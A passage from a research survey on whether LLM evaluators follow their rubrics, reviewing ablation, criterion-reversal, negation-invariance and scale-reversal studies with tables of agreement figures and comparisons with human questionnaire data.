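which runs from −0.61 to 0.998. The true figure is probably high, but Murugadoss and colleagues did not report it. Their results show that an evaluator could reach about the same agreement without the rubric. They don't show that the rubric left its verdicts unchanged.

### Removing only the definitions

Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Ask Me Like I'm Human*, removed only the definitions of the criteria. Their evaluators rated text that 17 systems had written from database entries in WebNLG, a benchmark with human ratings on five criteria. One prompt included the definitions from the original human evaluation, and another was the same prompt without them. The table gives the correlation between the evaluators' ratings and the human ratings for two of the criteria.

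| Evaluator | Correctness, with definition | Correctness, without | Text structure, with definition | Text structure, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| Command R+ | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

Removing the definition of correctness made Llama's ratings much worse, improved Mistral's and made no difference to those of Command R+, a much larger model. When Huidrom and Belz averaged the three evaluators' scores, these effects mostly disappeared. The correlation of the averaged scores fell from 0.95 to 0.92 on correctness and from 0.88 to 0.79 on data coverage, and it changed by at most 0.02 on the other three criteria. There is no such comparison for the paper's second dataset, the basketball summaries of ROTOWIRE, because the evaluators received only the original human instructions.

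Including a definition of text structure in the prompt lowered Mistral's correlation from 0.79 to 0.16. The definition should not make a reader worse at judging text structure, so something else about the longer prompt must have disrupted the scoring. Llama's fall from 0.93 to 0.25 could equally be a disruption, and therefore does not prove that Llama had understood the definition.

Results for essay scoring are similarly mixed. In *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, Yoshida (2025) found that three of four models scored essays by English learners about as accurately with a simplified rubric as with a detailed one. The fourth, Gemini 1.5 Flash, did worse as the rubric became more detailed.

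### When the rubric contains facts the evaluator lacks

A rubric can both specify what an evaluator should judge and supply facts. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) separated these two functions using twelve questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Six evaluators (GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort) graded the same answers three times: with the full rubric, with only the official answer, and with neither.

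Lin measured agreement between the evaluators with an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers. The correlation was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer, so removing the criteria and score levels made no measurable difference. Without the official answer, the correlation fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. The loss was concentrated in questions that the evaluators could not solve themselves, where the gap between the scores of good and bad answers shrank to about a third of its former size. The gap did not change on a mathematics question and one civics question.

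The evaluators' agreement depended on the answer key rather than the criteria. Comparing only the full rubric with no rubric could have suggested that they were following the criteria, because agreement collapsed without the rubric. The study had no human graders, so its figures measure consistency and cannot show whether the scores were right.

### What each item on a checklist contributes

Removal has a much larger effect when the rubric sets specific requirements. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had three Claude models grade security reports on invented cloud computing systems. The researchers had planted the weaknesses that a report should identify, so they knew which of the 72 reports were correct. Each rubric was a list of yes-or-no checks, and a report passed only if the evaluator answered yes to all of them.

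The default evaluator, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 95.8% of the correct reports when given six checks written by hand, but only 4.2% when given twelve checks written by another Claude model. Most of the checks that failed correct reports required something outside the task, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. The reports were the same in both cases, so a general impression of them cannot explain the difference. The number of checks cannot explain it either, because the evaluator passed only 20.8% of the correct reports with just the first four model-written checks.

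Without a rubric, all three evaluators passed every correct report, but they also passed most of the reports that had missed a planted weakness. Sonnet passed 100% of these flawed reports, Haiku 83.3% and Opus 75.0%. The flawed reports are discordant items because they read well but are incomplete. The evaluators needed a check for the missing finding. As Asgari and colleagues extended the handwritten list from two checks to four and then six, the share of flawed reports that Sonnet caught rose from 52.1% to 74.0% and then 100%, while the share of correct reports that passed stayed at 95.8%.

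The paper measures each check's contribution with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the participants. If the checks are added to an empty rubric in random order, a report fails at the first check answered "no", and that check gets the credit. If k checks are answered "no", each has a 1/k chance of being first, so each gets a credit of 1/k.

Suppose a rubric has four checks, A to D. Check A alone fails the first flawed report, A and B fail the second, and B, C and D fail the third. A's credit is 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, B's is 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.83, and C and D get 1/3 each. The credits add up to 3, the number of flawed reports caught. If D also fails a correct report by itself, it gets 1 point of blame. Deleting A would let the first flawed report pass. Deleting D would let the correct report pass, and the rubric would still catch all three flawed ones.

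This calculation uses stored answers, so it assumes that the answer to one check doesn't depend on which others are on the list. Asgari and colleagues tested the assumption by putting the same check on shorter and longer lists. Between 2.1% and 3.5% of the answers changed, barely more than the 0% to 3.2% that changed when they reran the same list.

Deleting one rubric question came close to a controlled removal test. The open question asked whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the system. When the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 revise the rubric, it deleted this question for nearly every system, calling it vague. The evaluator had caught 100% of reports with an unexpected omission, but this fell to 25.0% in one series of revisions and 8.3% in another. It still caught all 60 reports with other planted flaws. We would expect this pattern if the evaluator had been using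 the question.

Following the checks sometimes lowered agreement with people. On RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked whether responses were faithful to their sources, Sonnet without a checklist passed 80.6% of the faithful responses and caught 88.1% of the unfaithful ones. With ten generic checks, it passed 41.2% and caught 95.0%. Here too, Sonnet read the checks literally, and they forbade mild inferences that the human annotators had accepted.

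### Another item's rubric

Swapping rubrics between items is an easy control, because the borrowed rubric is well written and has a natural layout. Published examples are hard to find. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) took rubrics from random other medical questions, but used them to write bad answers and as examples for a model that was learning to write rubrics, never to grade an answer.

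In the study's removal test, Qwen evaluators picked a doctor's answer over a bad one more accurately with a rubric written for the question than with broader rubrics or none. But the test's design favored the question-specific rubrics, because the bad answers followed rubrics for unrelated questions and were likely to miss requirements specific to the question. Without a rubric, the evaluator also had to give one overall score instead of checking each requirement.

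Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to a mismatch control in *From Structure to Validity*. They edited correct answers so that each violated particular criteria, then asked evaluators to identify exactly which ones. Showing the broader headings that each criterion belonged to raised accuracy by 0.5 to 4.3 percentage points. To check that this gain came from the meaning of the headings rather than the extra text, they replaced the headings with unrelated ones from the same level of other branches. Accuracy fell in 11 of 12 comparisons, by at most 2 points.

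Qian and colleagues conclude that the evaluators benefited from the meaning of the headings. The evidence is weaker for one of their two evaluators, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On answers that violated a single criterion, the right headings raised its accuracy by 3.9 points over no headings, but replacing them with the wrong ones changed it by only −0.1 and +0.3 points in two samples. These samples included only some of the answers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the gain came from having any headings at all. The criteria themselves stayed correct throughout, so the experiment tested only the effect of context.

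Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, ran a related test on the internal activations of 25 small models. They took essays with deliberately worsened grammar and shifted each model's activations in a direction associated with grammar, or with another criterion such as vocabulary. The grammar direction changed the score only about 2% more than a direction for another criterion. None of these models had been trained to follow instructions, so the result may not apply to the evaluators people use.

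### No direct test with gibberish

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have replaced an evaluator's criterion with scrambled words or random strings and measured the effect on its verdicts. The results above concern missing, shortened, altered or mismatched text. Studies that put nonsense in the answer test something different, because an evaluator can still use a readable criterion to reject a nonsensical answer.

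Results from prompts with no criterion don't show how an evaluator would respond to a nonsense one. An evaluator can correctly follow "Rate the quality of this summary" as it stands, but a prompt that has random letters where the rubric should be is visibly broken. A model could guess what the writer wanted, refuse to score, treat the letters as a code or give everything a middling score. Current models may well behave differently from GPT-4 Turbo here, but that is a guess without an experiment.

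### Is judging general quality a sensible response?

If the test showed that the evaluator agreed with people just as closely under a gibberish criterion, a defender of the evaluator could argue that this is reasonable behavior. A prompt with an article, a summary and a request for a score from 1 to 5 makes the purpose fairly obvious, and a person given the same prompt with a corrupted rubric would probably rate the summary's overall quality too.

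There is good evidence that people given no usable instruction still mostly work out the intended task. Webson and Pavlick had found it difficult to imagine a person scoring 72%, as T0++ did, when the only text between the two sentences was a complaint about the inflections of Middle English. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) then tested people on such prompts. With the Middle English sentence, people scored 79%, compared with 83% for T0++ and 75% for GPT-4. The 79% is not directly comparable with the earlier 72% because the researchers chose easy examples for the later study. Webson and colleagues concluded that models' tendency to do the same is probably "more a feature than a bug".

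People and models differed when the instruction was meaningful but asked for a task other than inference. Webson and colleagues tested this with discordant items, sentence pairs on which the requested task and the inference task had opposite answers. People generally did what the prompt asked, while T0++ and Flan-T5, and to a lesser extent GPT-3.5, tended to continue with the inference task. GPT-4 behaved more like people, but its results varied widely between instructions. For example, when the prompt asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question, but GPT-4 answered as if it were still being asked whether one sentence followed from the other.

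A gibberish test cannot distinguish an evaluator that ignores every criterion from one that applies any criterion it can read and otherwise judges general quality. Both would still agree closely with people when the criterion is gibberish. The test does show that this level of agreement is possible without a readable criterion, which is enough to undermine agreement as evidence that an evaluator applies the criterion.

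Researchers can make the default less reasonable by telling the evaluator what to do when the criterion doesn't settle the matter. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) examines rubrics that list several criteria but give no rule for conflicts between them, and notes that an evaluator can agree with a person even when such a rubric leaves the winner open. The paper's audit uses an explicit rule under which an answer wins only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, identical results are a tie, and the evaluator must defer when results conflict. A gibberish test could likewise include an option such as "the criterion is unreadable". If an evaluator had this option and still returned its usual scores, they could not be explained as a reasonable response to a bad prompt.

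Even a sensible default can cause trouble if a software fault deletes the rubric, because the person running the evaluation needs a sign that something is wrong. In the security study, the Claude evaluators that received no rubric returned ordinary-looking passes, including for most of the reports that had missed a weakness.

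## Reversing what the criterion asks for

An evaluator can reasonably fall back on general quality when its criterion is gibberish, but not when the criterion is reversed, because a reversed criterion is still readable. The researcher also knows in advance how a correct verdict must change. This differs from the scale reversals of Kim and colleagues, where only the numbers change and the judgment should stay the same.

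Reversal also turns most of a dataset into discordant items. In the earlier example with 100 answers, asking for inaccurate answers instead of accurate ones would raise the number of discordant items from 20 to 80.

### Writing a reversed criterion

The new criterion should be an exact negation of the old one, so that every answer meets one and fails the other. It is easy to write an opposite instead, and an answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. Suppose the original criterion for a medical chatbot is "The reply tells the user to see a doctor." An opposite is "The reply tells the user not to see a doctor," and a reply that doesn't mention doctors fails both. The exact negation is "The reply does not tell the user to see a doctor."

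| Reply | Original | Exact negation: "does not tell the user to see a doctor" | Opposite: "tells the user not to see a doctor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "See a doctor this week." | Met | Not met | Not met |
| "You don't need a doctor for this." | Not met | Met | Met |
| "Rest and drink plenty of water." | Not met | Met | Not met |

The third reply never mentions doctors, so an evaluator that returns "not met" for both the original criterion and its opposite is right both times. A researcher who expects the verdict to change will wrongly record a failure.

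*Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, defines negation consistency by the same rule, that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. In one example from the survey, Llama 2 70B broke this rule by answering "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not.

The negation of "no detail conflicts with the article" is "at least one detail conflicts". "Every detail conflicts" is too strong, because a reply with only some conflicting details satisfies neither it nor the original. With conditional criteria, a reply can instead satisfy both versions. For example, a reply that names no dose satisfies both "if the reply names a dose, the dose is correct" and "if the reply names a dose, the dose is wrong". The exact negation of the first is "the reply names a dose, and the dose is wrong". Comparisons are simpler, because "worse"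 reverses "better" for every pair except a tie.

Accuracy also depends on how the negation is worded. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on yes-or-no questions about simple inferences. Average accuracy was 52.3% when the question began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", and 33.6% when it used "not correct" or "not valid" instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%. A question like "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like a request for agreement, so some of the answers counted as errors may reflect a reasonable reading. Writing the criterion as a statement avoids this ambiguity.

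The prompt must also make clear that "met" no longer means "good". *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, includes criteria that describe faults. Its instructions explain at some length that the evaluator should return "true" when an answer has the fault described, even though the answer then loses points.

### Predicting verdicts from the criterion alone

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues report the most direct reversal tests of an evaluator in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2026 paper whose title resembles that of the MT-Bench study. Before those tests, they examined whether a program could predict an evaluator's verdicts without seeing the answers.

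The researchers used HealthBench, a set of about 5,000 health conversations, each with its own criteria written by clinicians. Four small models wrote replies, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the evaluator, judged whether each reply met each criterion. They then trained PubMedBERT, a small language model built for biomedical text, to predict these verdicts from the wording of the criterion, using 80% of the data for training and the rest for testing.

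| Model that wrote the replies | Classifier's accuracy | Accuracy of always predicting the more common verdict | Classifier's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 82.6% | 89.4% | 80.1% |
| Llama | 84.2% | 88.1% | 81.7% |
| MedGemma | 88.6% | 83.4% | 86.7% |
| MedLlama | 90.0% | 78.3% | 88.1% |

For two of the four models, a rule that always predicts the same verdict would be more accurate, although this comparison is rough because the two columns may not cover the same items. Balanced accuracy is more informative because it averages the accuracies on the "met" and "violated" cases, so a constant prediction scores 50%. By this measure, the wording clearly carries information about the verdict.

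That information need not come from a fault in the evaluator. Almost any reply will meet a criterion such as "suggests talking to a doctor", while few will meet one that requires mentioning a rare drug interaction. A classifier that learned which criteria are hard could therefore predict the verdicts of a perfect evaluator. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that confounding alone is an unlikely explanation because the classifier isn't given the reply. Hiding the reply doesn't rule out confounding, though, because the classifier can still infer difficulty from the criterion. A better control would train the same classifier on expert verdicts. If it predicted those equally well, difficulty would be enough to explain the result.

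### Reversing the answer

Bagaria and colleagues ran two further experiments to rule out difficulty as an explanation. In the first, they kept the criterion the same and changed the reply. For each of 500 conversations, Mistral-7B wrote one reply meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it, and Qwen judged each separately. The paper reports the outcomes for 493 valid pairs, arranged below.

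| | Violating reply passed | Violating reply failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying reply passed | 107 | 186 | 293 |
| Satisfying reply failed | 88 | 112 | 200 |
| Total | 195 | 298 | 493 |

The evaluator gave the expected pair of verdicts in 186 cases, or 37.7%. In 88 cases it got both replies wrong. In the remaining 219, or 44.4%, it gave both the same verdict. (The paper's text puts this last figure at 39.6%, which doesn't match its own table.)

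The evaluator responded to content, but weakly. It passed 59% of the replies that satisfied the criterion (293 of 493) and 40% of those that violated it (195 of 493). An evaluator that ignored the replies would have passed both kinds equally often, and a 20-point gap over this many pairs is very unlikely to be chance.

The table also bears on the first experiment. If the wording of the criterion largely decided the verdict, the two replies in a pair would get the same verdict unusually often. Two unrelated verdicts with these pass rates would match in 0.594 × 0.396 + 0.406 × 0.604 = 48% of pairs, and the actual figure is slightly lower, at 44.4%. The table therefore shows no sign that each criterion pulled the evaluator toward a fixed verdict. The difficulty explanation predicts this, because replies written for a particular criterion make hard criteria about as easy to meet as simple ones.

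Some of the errors may come from the 7-billion-parameter model that wrote the replies, since it may not always have satisfied or violated the criteria as instructed. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand but give no error rate for them. They also ran the models at a fairly high temperature, 1.0, and did not measure whether repeated runs agreed.

### Reversing the criterion

In the second experiment, Bagaria and colleagues took 1,000 conversations with replies from Gemma and Llama, left the replies unchanged, and had Mistral-7B rewrite each criterion to mean the opposite.

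| Verdicts under the original and reversed criterion | Gemma's replies | Llama's replies |
|---|---|---|
| One "met", one "violated" | 168 (16.8%) | 322 (32.2%) |
| Both "met" | 8 (0.8%) | 31 (3.1%) |
| Both "violated" | 824 (82.4%) | 646 (64.7%) |

If the new criteria were exact negations, every pair should be in the first row. The paper concludes that the evaluator is not very sensitive to changes in the criterion.

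However, the evaluator rarely returned "met". With exact negations, half of all verdicts should be "met", but the share was 9% for Gemma's replies and 19% for Llama's. These low rates are enough to produce the whole table. For Gemma, the evaluator returned "met" 133 times under one version of the criteria and 51 times under the other. If the two verdicts on each reply were independent, both would be "violated" in 0.867 × 0.949 = 82.3% of pairs, and the observed figure is 82.4%. For Llama, the same calculation gives 64.4%, and the observed figure is 64.7%.

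The change rates of 16.8% and 32.2% are therefore no evidence that the evaluator took the reversal into account. The higher rate for Llama doesn't indicate that it did so better there, because that rate follows from the evaluator answering "met" more often. The rates also don't show that the evaluator kept its earlier verdict on each item. It may have applied the reversed criterion correctly to some items and repeated its earlier verdict on others, with the two effects happening to cancel out, but a general tendency to answer "violated" is a simpler explanation.

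Other models have shown a similar tendency. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models questions about legal texts, wording each question in several ways. A neutral version asked whether a clause was valid or void, another asked "Is this clause valid?" and another asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Braun concludes that in English the models tend to answer "no", whether that means agreeing or disagreeing with the claim.

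The figures for the "disagree" question suggest a slightly different tendency, to reject whatever statement the prompt contains. Llama 3.1 8B chose the second option, such as "void", for 479 of the 3,394 English questions in the neutral form. It answered "no" to the plain yes-or-no question 1,391 times and "yes, I disagree" to the "disagree" question 2,004 times. All five models rejected the statement more often in both of these forms than in the neutral one. This tendency would also produce "violated" under both a criterion and its reversal.

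A fixed habit cannot be the full explanation, though, because the same evaluator passed 49% of the replies in the answer-reversal experiment. The difference may come from the replies used here, which Gemma and Llama had written without reference to any criterion, so many probably failed by leaving something out. If Mistral turned "tells the user to see a doctor" into "tells the user not to see a doctor", a reply that mentioned no doctor would fail both, and "violated" would be correct both times. Bagaria and colleagues checked by hand that the intended meaning had been reversed, but both opposites and exact negations fit that description. Sorting the rewritten criteria into opposites and exact negations would show how many of the 824 pairs were errors.

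### Asking which answer is worse

In *GRP* (goal-reversed prompting), Song, Zheng and Luo (2025) reversed a comparison instead of a criterion by asking evaluators which of two answers was worse and inferring that the other was better. They wanted to improve accuracy, not to test understanding.

The test used JudgeBench, a benchmark in which one answer in each pair is objectively better, and showed every pair in both orders. An evaluator got credit only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. On 350 pairs of answers written by GPT-4o, all three evaluators were more accurate when asked which answer was worse than when asked which was better.

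| Evaluator | Asked for the better answer | Asked for the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.71% | 66.23% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57.14% | 59.43% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.00% | 66.00% |

These evaluators appeared to pass a reversal test easily, but the test can't show whether they followed the reversed question, because the correct label for a given pair was the same under both prompts. In the ordinary prompt, the label A>B meant "Assistant A is better". In the reversed prompt, B>A meant "Assistant A is worse".

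Take the bridge summaries again, where A is polished but wrong and B is clumsy but accurate. Three evaluators that all recognize B as the more accurate summary could respond to "worse" like this:

| What the evaluator does | Label it prints | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reads "worse" and chooses "Assistant A is worse" | B>A | Correct |
| Ignores "worse" and prints its usual label for preferring B | B>A | Correct |
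| Ignores "worse" and chooses the option that names Assistant B | A>B | Wrong |

High accuracy shows only that the third behavior is uncommon. The second evaluator scores perfectly without detecting the reversal. Asking for a single letter would fix this, because the correct reply would then change from B to A.

The improvement is evidence that the new wording affected the evaluators, but the cause is unclear. Song, Zheng and Luo suggest that finding a flaw may be easier than defending a winner, or that asking for the worse answer may counteract a tendency to approve. They tested neither idea, but they cite larger gains on mathematics and reasoning as support for the first. Claude did improve most in those areas (from 60.71% to 76.79% on mathematics), but GPT-4o got slightly worse at mathematics and gained most on knowledge questions. Some of the improvement also came from evaluators contradicting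 themselves less often when the answers swapped places.

### Negation invariance

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) had already used the cleaner format in *Aligning with Logic*. They asked evaluators "Which summary candidate has better coherence?" and then repeated the question with "worse" in place of "better". The evaluator could reply only A or B, so one that ignored "worse" would give the same letter both times and fail the test.

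Their measure, negation invariance, is the share of comparisons in which the letter changes as it should. For n answers it is

s = (1 / (n(n − 1))) · Σ 1[F′(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ¬F(xᵢ, xⱼ)]

Here F is the choice under "better", ¬F is the other answer, and F′ is the choice under "worse". The sum covers every pair in both orders, and the bracket is 1 when ¬F and F′ match and 0 otherwise. Three summaries make six ordered pairs, so an evaluator that switches its answer on four of them scores 4/6, or 67%. Despite the name, this is a directional test in the terms used here, since the verdict has to change.

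A perfect evaluator scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%. An evaluator that always ignores "worse" scores 0%, as does one that always picks the first answer. The table shows some of the results for coherence on SummEval.

| Evaluator | Agreement with people | Negation invariance | Negation invariance when reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 58.3% | 84.0% | 40.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.6% | 51.2% | 58.0% |
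| Llama 3 8B | 67.8% | 48.9% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 72.7% | 84.9% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 73.8% | 78.2% | 81.3% |

Llama 3 8B agreed with people more often than Llama 2 13B did, but it handled the reversed criterion worse. It switched its choice on only half of the comparisons, while Llama 2 switched on 84%.

Llama 3's choice also changed in 24% of comparisons when the two summaries swapped places, and an evaluator that favors the first position will fail some reversals for that reason. Its 48.9% score therefore doesn't mean that it ignored "worse" on the other half. A low score shows that something other than the question is influencing the verdict, but not what it is.

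Liu and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B on human comparisons of summaries, which separates agreement from reading more clearly.

| Training | Agreement with people | Negation invariance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 63.8% |
| Comparisons with some labels flipped at random | 70.3% | 61.0% |
| The same comparisons, cleaned up and expanded | 70.1% | 60.8% |
| The cleaned set plus "worse" versions | 69.7% | 87.9% |

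Ordinary training raised agreement by about six points but did not improve how the model handled the reversal. Adding "worse" questions to the training raised negation invariance by 27 points and left agreement almost unchanged. However, the trained model may only have learned to switch letters when it sees "worse". Liu and colleagues did not test it on criteria reversed with different wording.

### Newer models and negation

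All the evaluators in these reversal experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and current models are far more capable. Nobody appears to have published a criterion-reversal test on the strongest evaluators of 2026. But three recent studies show how newer models handle negation, one of the skills such a test requires.

The closest study, *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (Han and Kim, 2026), tests rubric wording. It states 12 criteria for counseling conversations in several forms with the same meaning. For example, one criterion required the counselor to summarize the conversation in the final turn, and its negated form required the counselor not to finish that turn without summarizing. The verdict should stay the same, so this is an invariance test that complements a reversal test.

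Six inexpensive models gave different verdicts to the two forms in 12.1% of cases with English criteria and 14.1% with Korean ones. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in the study, did so in 0% and 3.5% of the constructed test cases, although some of its verdicts were missing because its replies exceeded the length limit. In one error, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counselor had summarized the conversation, but it applied the Korean negated criterion backwards and returned "violated".

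Han and Kim argue that whenever the two verdicts differ, one must be wrong. This claim is a little too strong for some of their criteria. One criterion requires a counselor who gives advice for the first time to add, in the same turn, that the client is free to decide. If the counselor never gives advice, "not applicable" is a sensible verdict. The negated form forbids giving advice without that remark, and a counselor who gives none has arguably met it.

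Opus 5.5's near-perfect consistency suggests that it can parse a negated criterion, but not that it used the criterion. An evaluator that judged every conversation by general impression would also give the same verdict for both forms, so only a reversal could distinguish it from one that used the criterion.

Open-ended questions have given newer models more trouble. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly and inserted a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%. In the remaining cases, they repeated the original answer, such as "Madrid". The six open models in the study were more likely to repeat an answer when they had been more confident of it originally. If evaluators behave the same way, reversing a criterion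 could fail most often when they are most confident of their original judgment.

The comparison is limited because hardly anyone would ask for a city that is not the capital of Spain, so a model might read the "not" as a mistake. A request for the less accurate of two summaries is more natural, and it is also easier because the only alternative to the original choice is the other summary.

Hasan and colleagues found that many models favor "yes" or "no" regardless of the question. They calculated each model's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no", and called the lower of the two its "competence floor". Always answering "yes" scores 0 and random guessing scores 0.5. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 0.5, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.64 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.57.

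But some of their reversed questions are opposites of the originals rather than exact negations. One set starts from a premise such as "Savir might be at the party" and asks whether it is true that Savir will probably be there. The expected answer is "no", because "might" doesn't imply "probably". The reversed question asks whether it is *false* that Savir will probably be there, and the expected answer is "yes". But the premise doesn't establish that either, so "no" is a defensible answer to both questions. Gemma 4 31B was right 85% of the time on these "true" and "false" versions, and essentially every time on "Is it valid to conclude that...?" and "Is it invalid to conclude that...?", which are exact negations. A reversal that isn't an exact negation can therefore make a capable model look as if it answers from habit.

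### How people handle reversed questions

A failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often careful people would fail the same test. The closest human evidence comes from questionnaires, which often include reversed statements ("I feel tired" as well as "I feel fit") to catch people who agree with everything.

People sometimes mishandle these reversals. *Confidence in mathematics is confounded by responses to reverse-coded items* cites a study in which answers to positive and negative wordings of the same content agreed poorly to moderately, with intraclass correlations between 0.35 and 0.76. It also cites confusion rates as high as 53% among children in grades 3 to 5. Adults can do much better, and in *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items*, only 2% to 3% of respondents gave sharply conflicting answers to reversed pairs of statements about general fatigue.

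Some of the causes also appeared in the tests on models. *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* lists inattention as one cause, since a reader can miss the word "not". *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, a guide to questionnaire design, warns that negated statements are not exact opposites of the direct ones and that a simple "not" is especially confusing.

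People may not treat even "better" and "worse" as exact opposites. In 1993 the psychologist Eldar Shafir reported that people asked to choose an option and people asked to reject one could both pick the option with more good features and more bad features than the alternative. This may be because choosing draws attention to strengths and rejecting draws attention to weaknesses. If LLM evaluators worked this way, one that understood "worse" could still pick the same answer as both better and worse.

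The effect itself is in dispute. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, repeated the study with eight choice problems and found an overall effect of −0.01 standard deviations, effectively zero. FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, a record of replication attempts, also lists a failed replication from 2018. In response, *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later* (2024) argues that some of the original features no longer seem good or bad as they once did, and reports that the effect returned in full with updated features.

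None of these figures can serve as a pass mark for an evaluator, because questionnaires ask people about themselves, whereas an evaluator judges a text. A usable pass mark would come from giving human raters the same answers and the same reversed criteria as the evaluator, but none of the reversal experiments on evaluators did this.

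## Reversing the scale or the order while the meaning stays the same

Scale and order reversals are invariance tests, so the evaluator's judgment should stay the same, whereas reversing a criterion should change it. If a scale or order reversal changes the judgment, something besides the content affected it.

### How scale reversal works

The clumsy summary of the bridge article has no conflicting details, so it deserves a 5 on the original scale and a 1 on the reversed one. As before, the researcher converts the reversed score to the original scale by subtracting it from the sum of the lowest and highest possible scores, which is 6 on a five-point scale and 11 on a ten-point one.

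| What the evaluator does | Original scale | Reversed scale | Converted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the level descriptions | 5 | 1 | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| Ignores them and repeats its number | 5 | 5 | 6 − 5 = 1 |

An answer that deserves a 3 reveals nothing, because 6 − 3 is also 3.

Kim and colleagues ran this test on seven evaluators and five benchmarks: SummEval, MT-Bench, JudgeBench, RewardBench (which pairs good answers with worse ones) and BiGGen-Bench (which has a separate rubric for each task). The evaluators scored every answer by itself, even on benchmarks made of pairs. Each made three passes, two with the original scale and one with the reversed scale.

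### Allowing for ordinary inconsistency

The repeated pass measures ordinary inconsistency, which can be large. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had models score each answer ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and even the best models gave inconsistent scores about a quarter of the time. Kim and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which should remove most of this variation, but gpt-5.4 still changed 14% of its SummEval scores when given the same prompt again.

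The paper therefore measures what reversal costs beyond this inconsistency:

deficit = repeat agreement − agreement after reversal

Both terms count only exact matches. The table shows six of the seven evaluators on SummEval, with deficits calculated before rounding.

| Evaluator | Repeat agreement | Agreement after reversal | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.806 | 0.779 | 0.027 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.042 |
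| gpt-5-mini | 0.796 | 0.755 | 0.042 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.782 | 0.705 | 0.077 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.169 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.901 | 0.652 | 0.249 |

Reversal lowers agreement four times as much for Gemma as for gpt-5.4, although their agreement after reversal is similar (0.808 and 0.819). Gemma's drop is larger because it reproduces its own scores almost perfectly without reversal.

Across the 35 combinations of evaluator and benchmark, the deficit was above zero in 34 and above 0.02 in 30. Kim and colleagues chose 0.02 as a rough threshold for practical importance, not statistical significance. In 25 of those 30 cases, the 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero. Larger models did not always have smaller deficits. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model had a larger deficit than the 27-billion-parameter one on four of the five benchmarks.

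The intervals are much wider for the three OpenAI models available only through an API, probably because only the four open models ran on the benchmarks at full scale. On BiGGen-Bench, gpt-5-mini's deficit was 0.008 with an interval reaching 0.100, while gpt-oss-120B's was 0.044 with an interval reaching only 0.061. A small deficit for gpt-5-mini or gpt-5.4 is therefore weak evidence that the model is unaffected.

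The deficit also depends slightly on the choice of baseline. When gpt-4o-mini repeated the reversed prompt on part of SummEval, it matched itself on 86.6% of scores, compared with 90.2% for the original prompt. Using the average of the two as the baseline reduces its deficit there from 25.2 to 23.4 percentage points. Some of the deficit therefore arises because the model is less consistent on an unfamiliar scale, but most of it remains.

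The prompts could also be at fault. The original SummEval prompt reserves "5 (top score)" for cases where the evaluator can hardly find a flaw, and the BiGGen-Bench prompt labels its model solution "Score 5". If those numbers stayed the same when the scale was reversed, the prompts contradicted themselves, and even a careful reader could have scored answers wrongly. The paper describes the prompts as identical apart from the score scale, which doesn't settle whether those numbers changed. No people scored answers on the reversed scale, so we don't know how often a person used to five-star ratings would make mistakes.

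### How much of the scale the evaluators followed

The same figures also count in the evaluators' favor. An evaluator that ignored the level descriptions and repeated its number would agree with itself after conversion only where it had given a 3. Suppose it gave 100 answers these scores:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 25 |
| Converted score if it repeats the number | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

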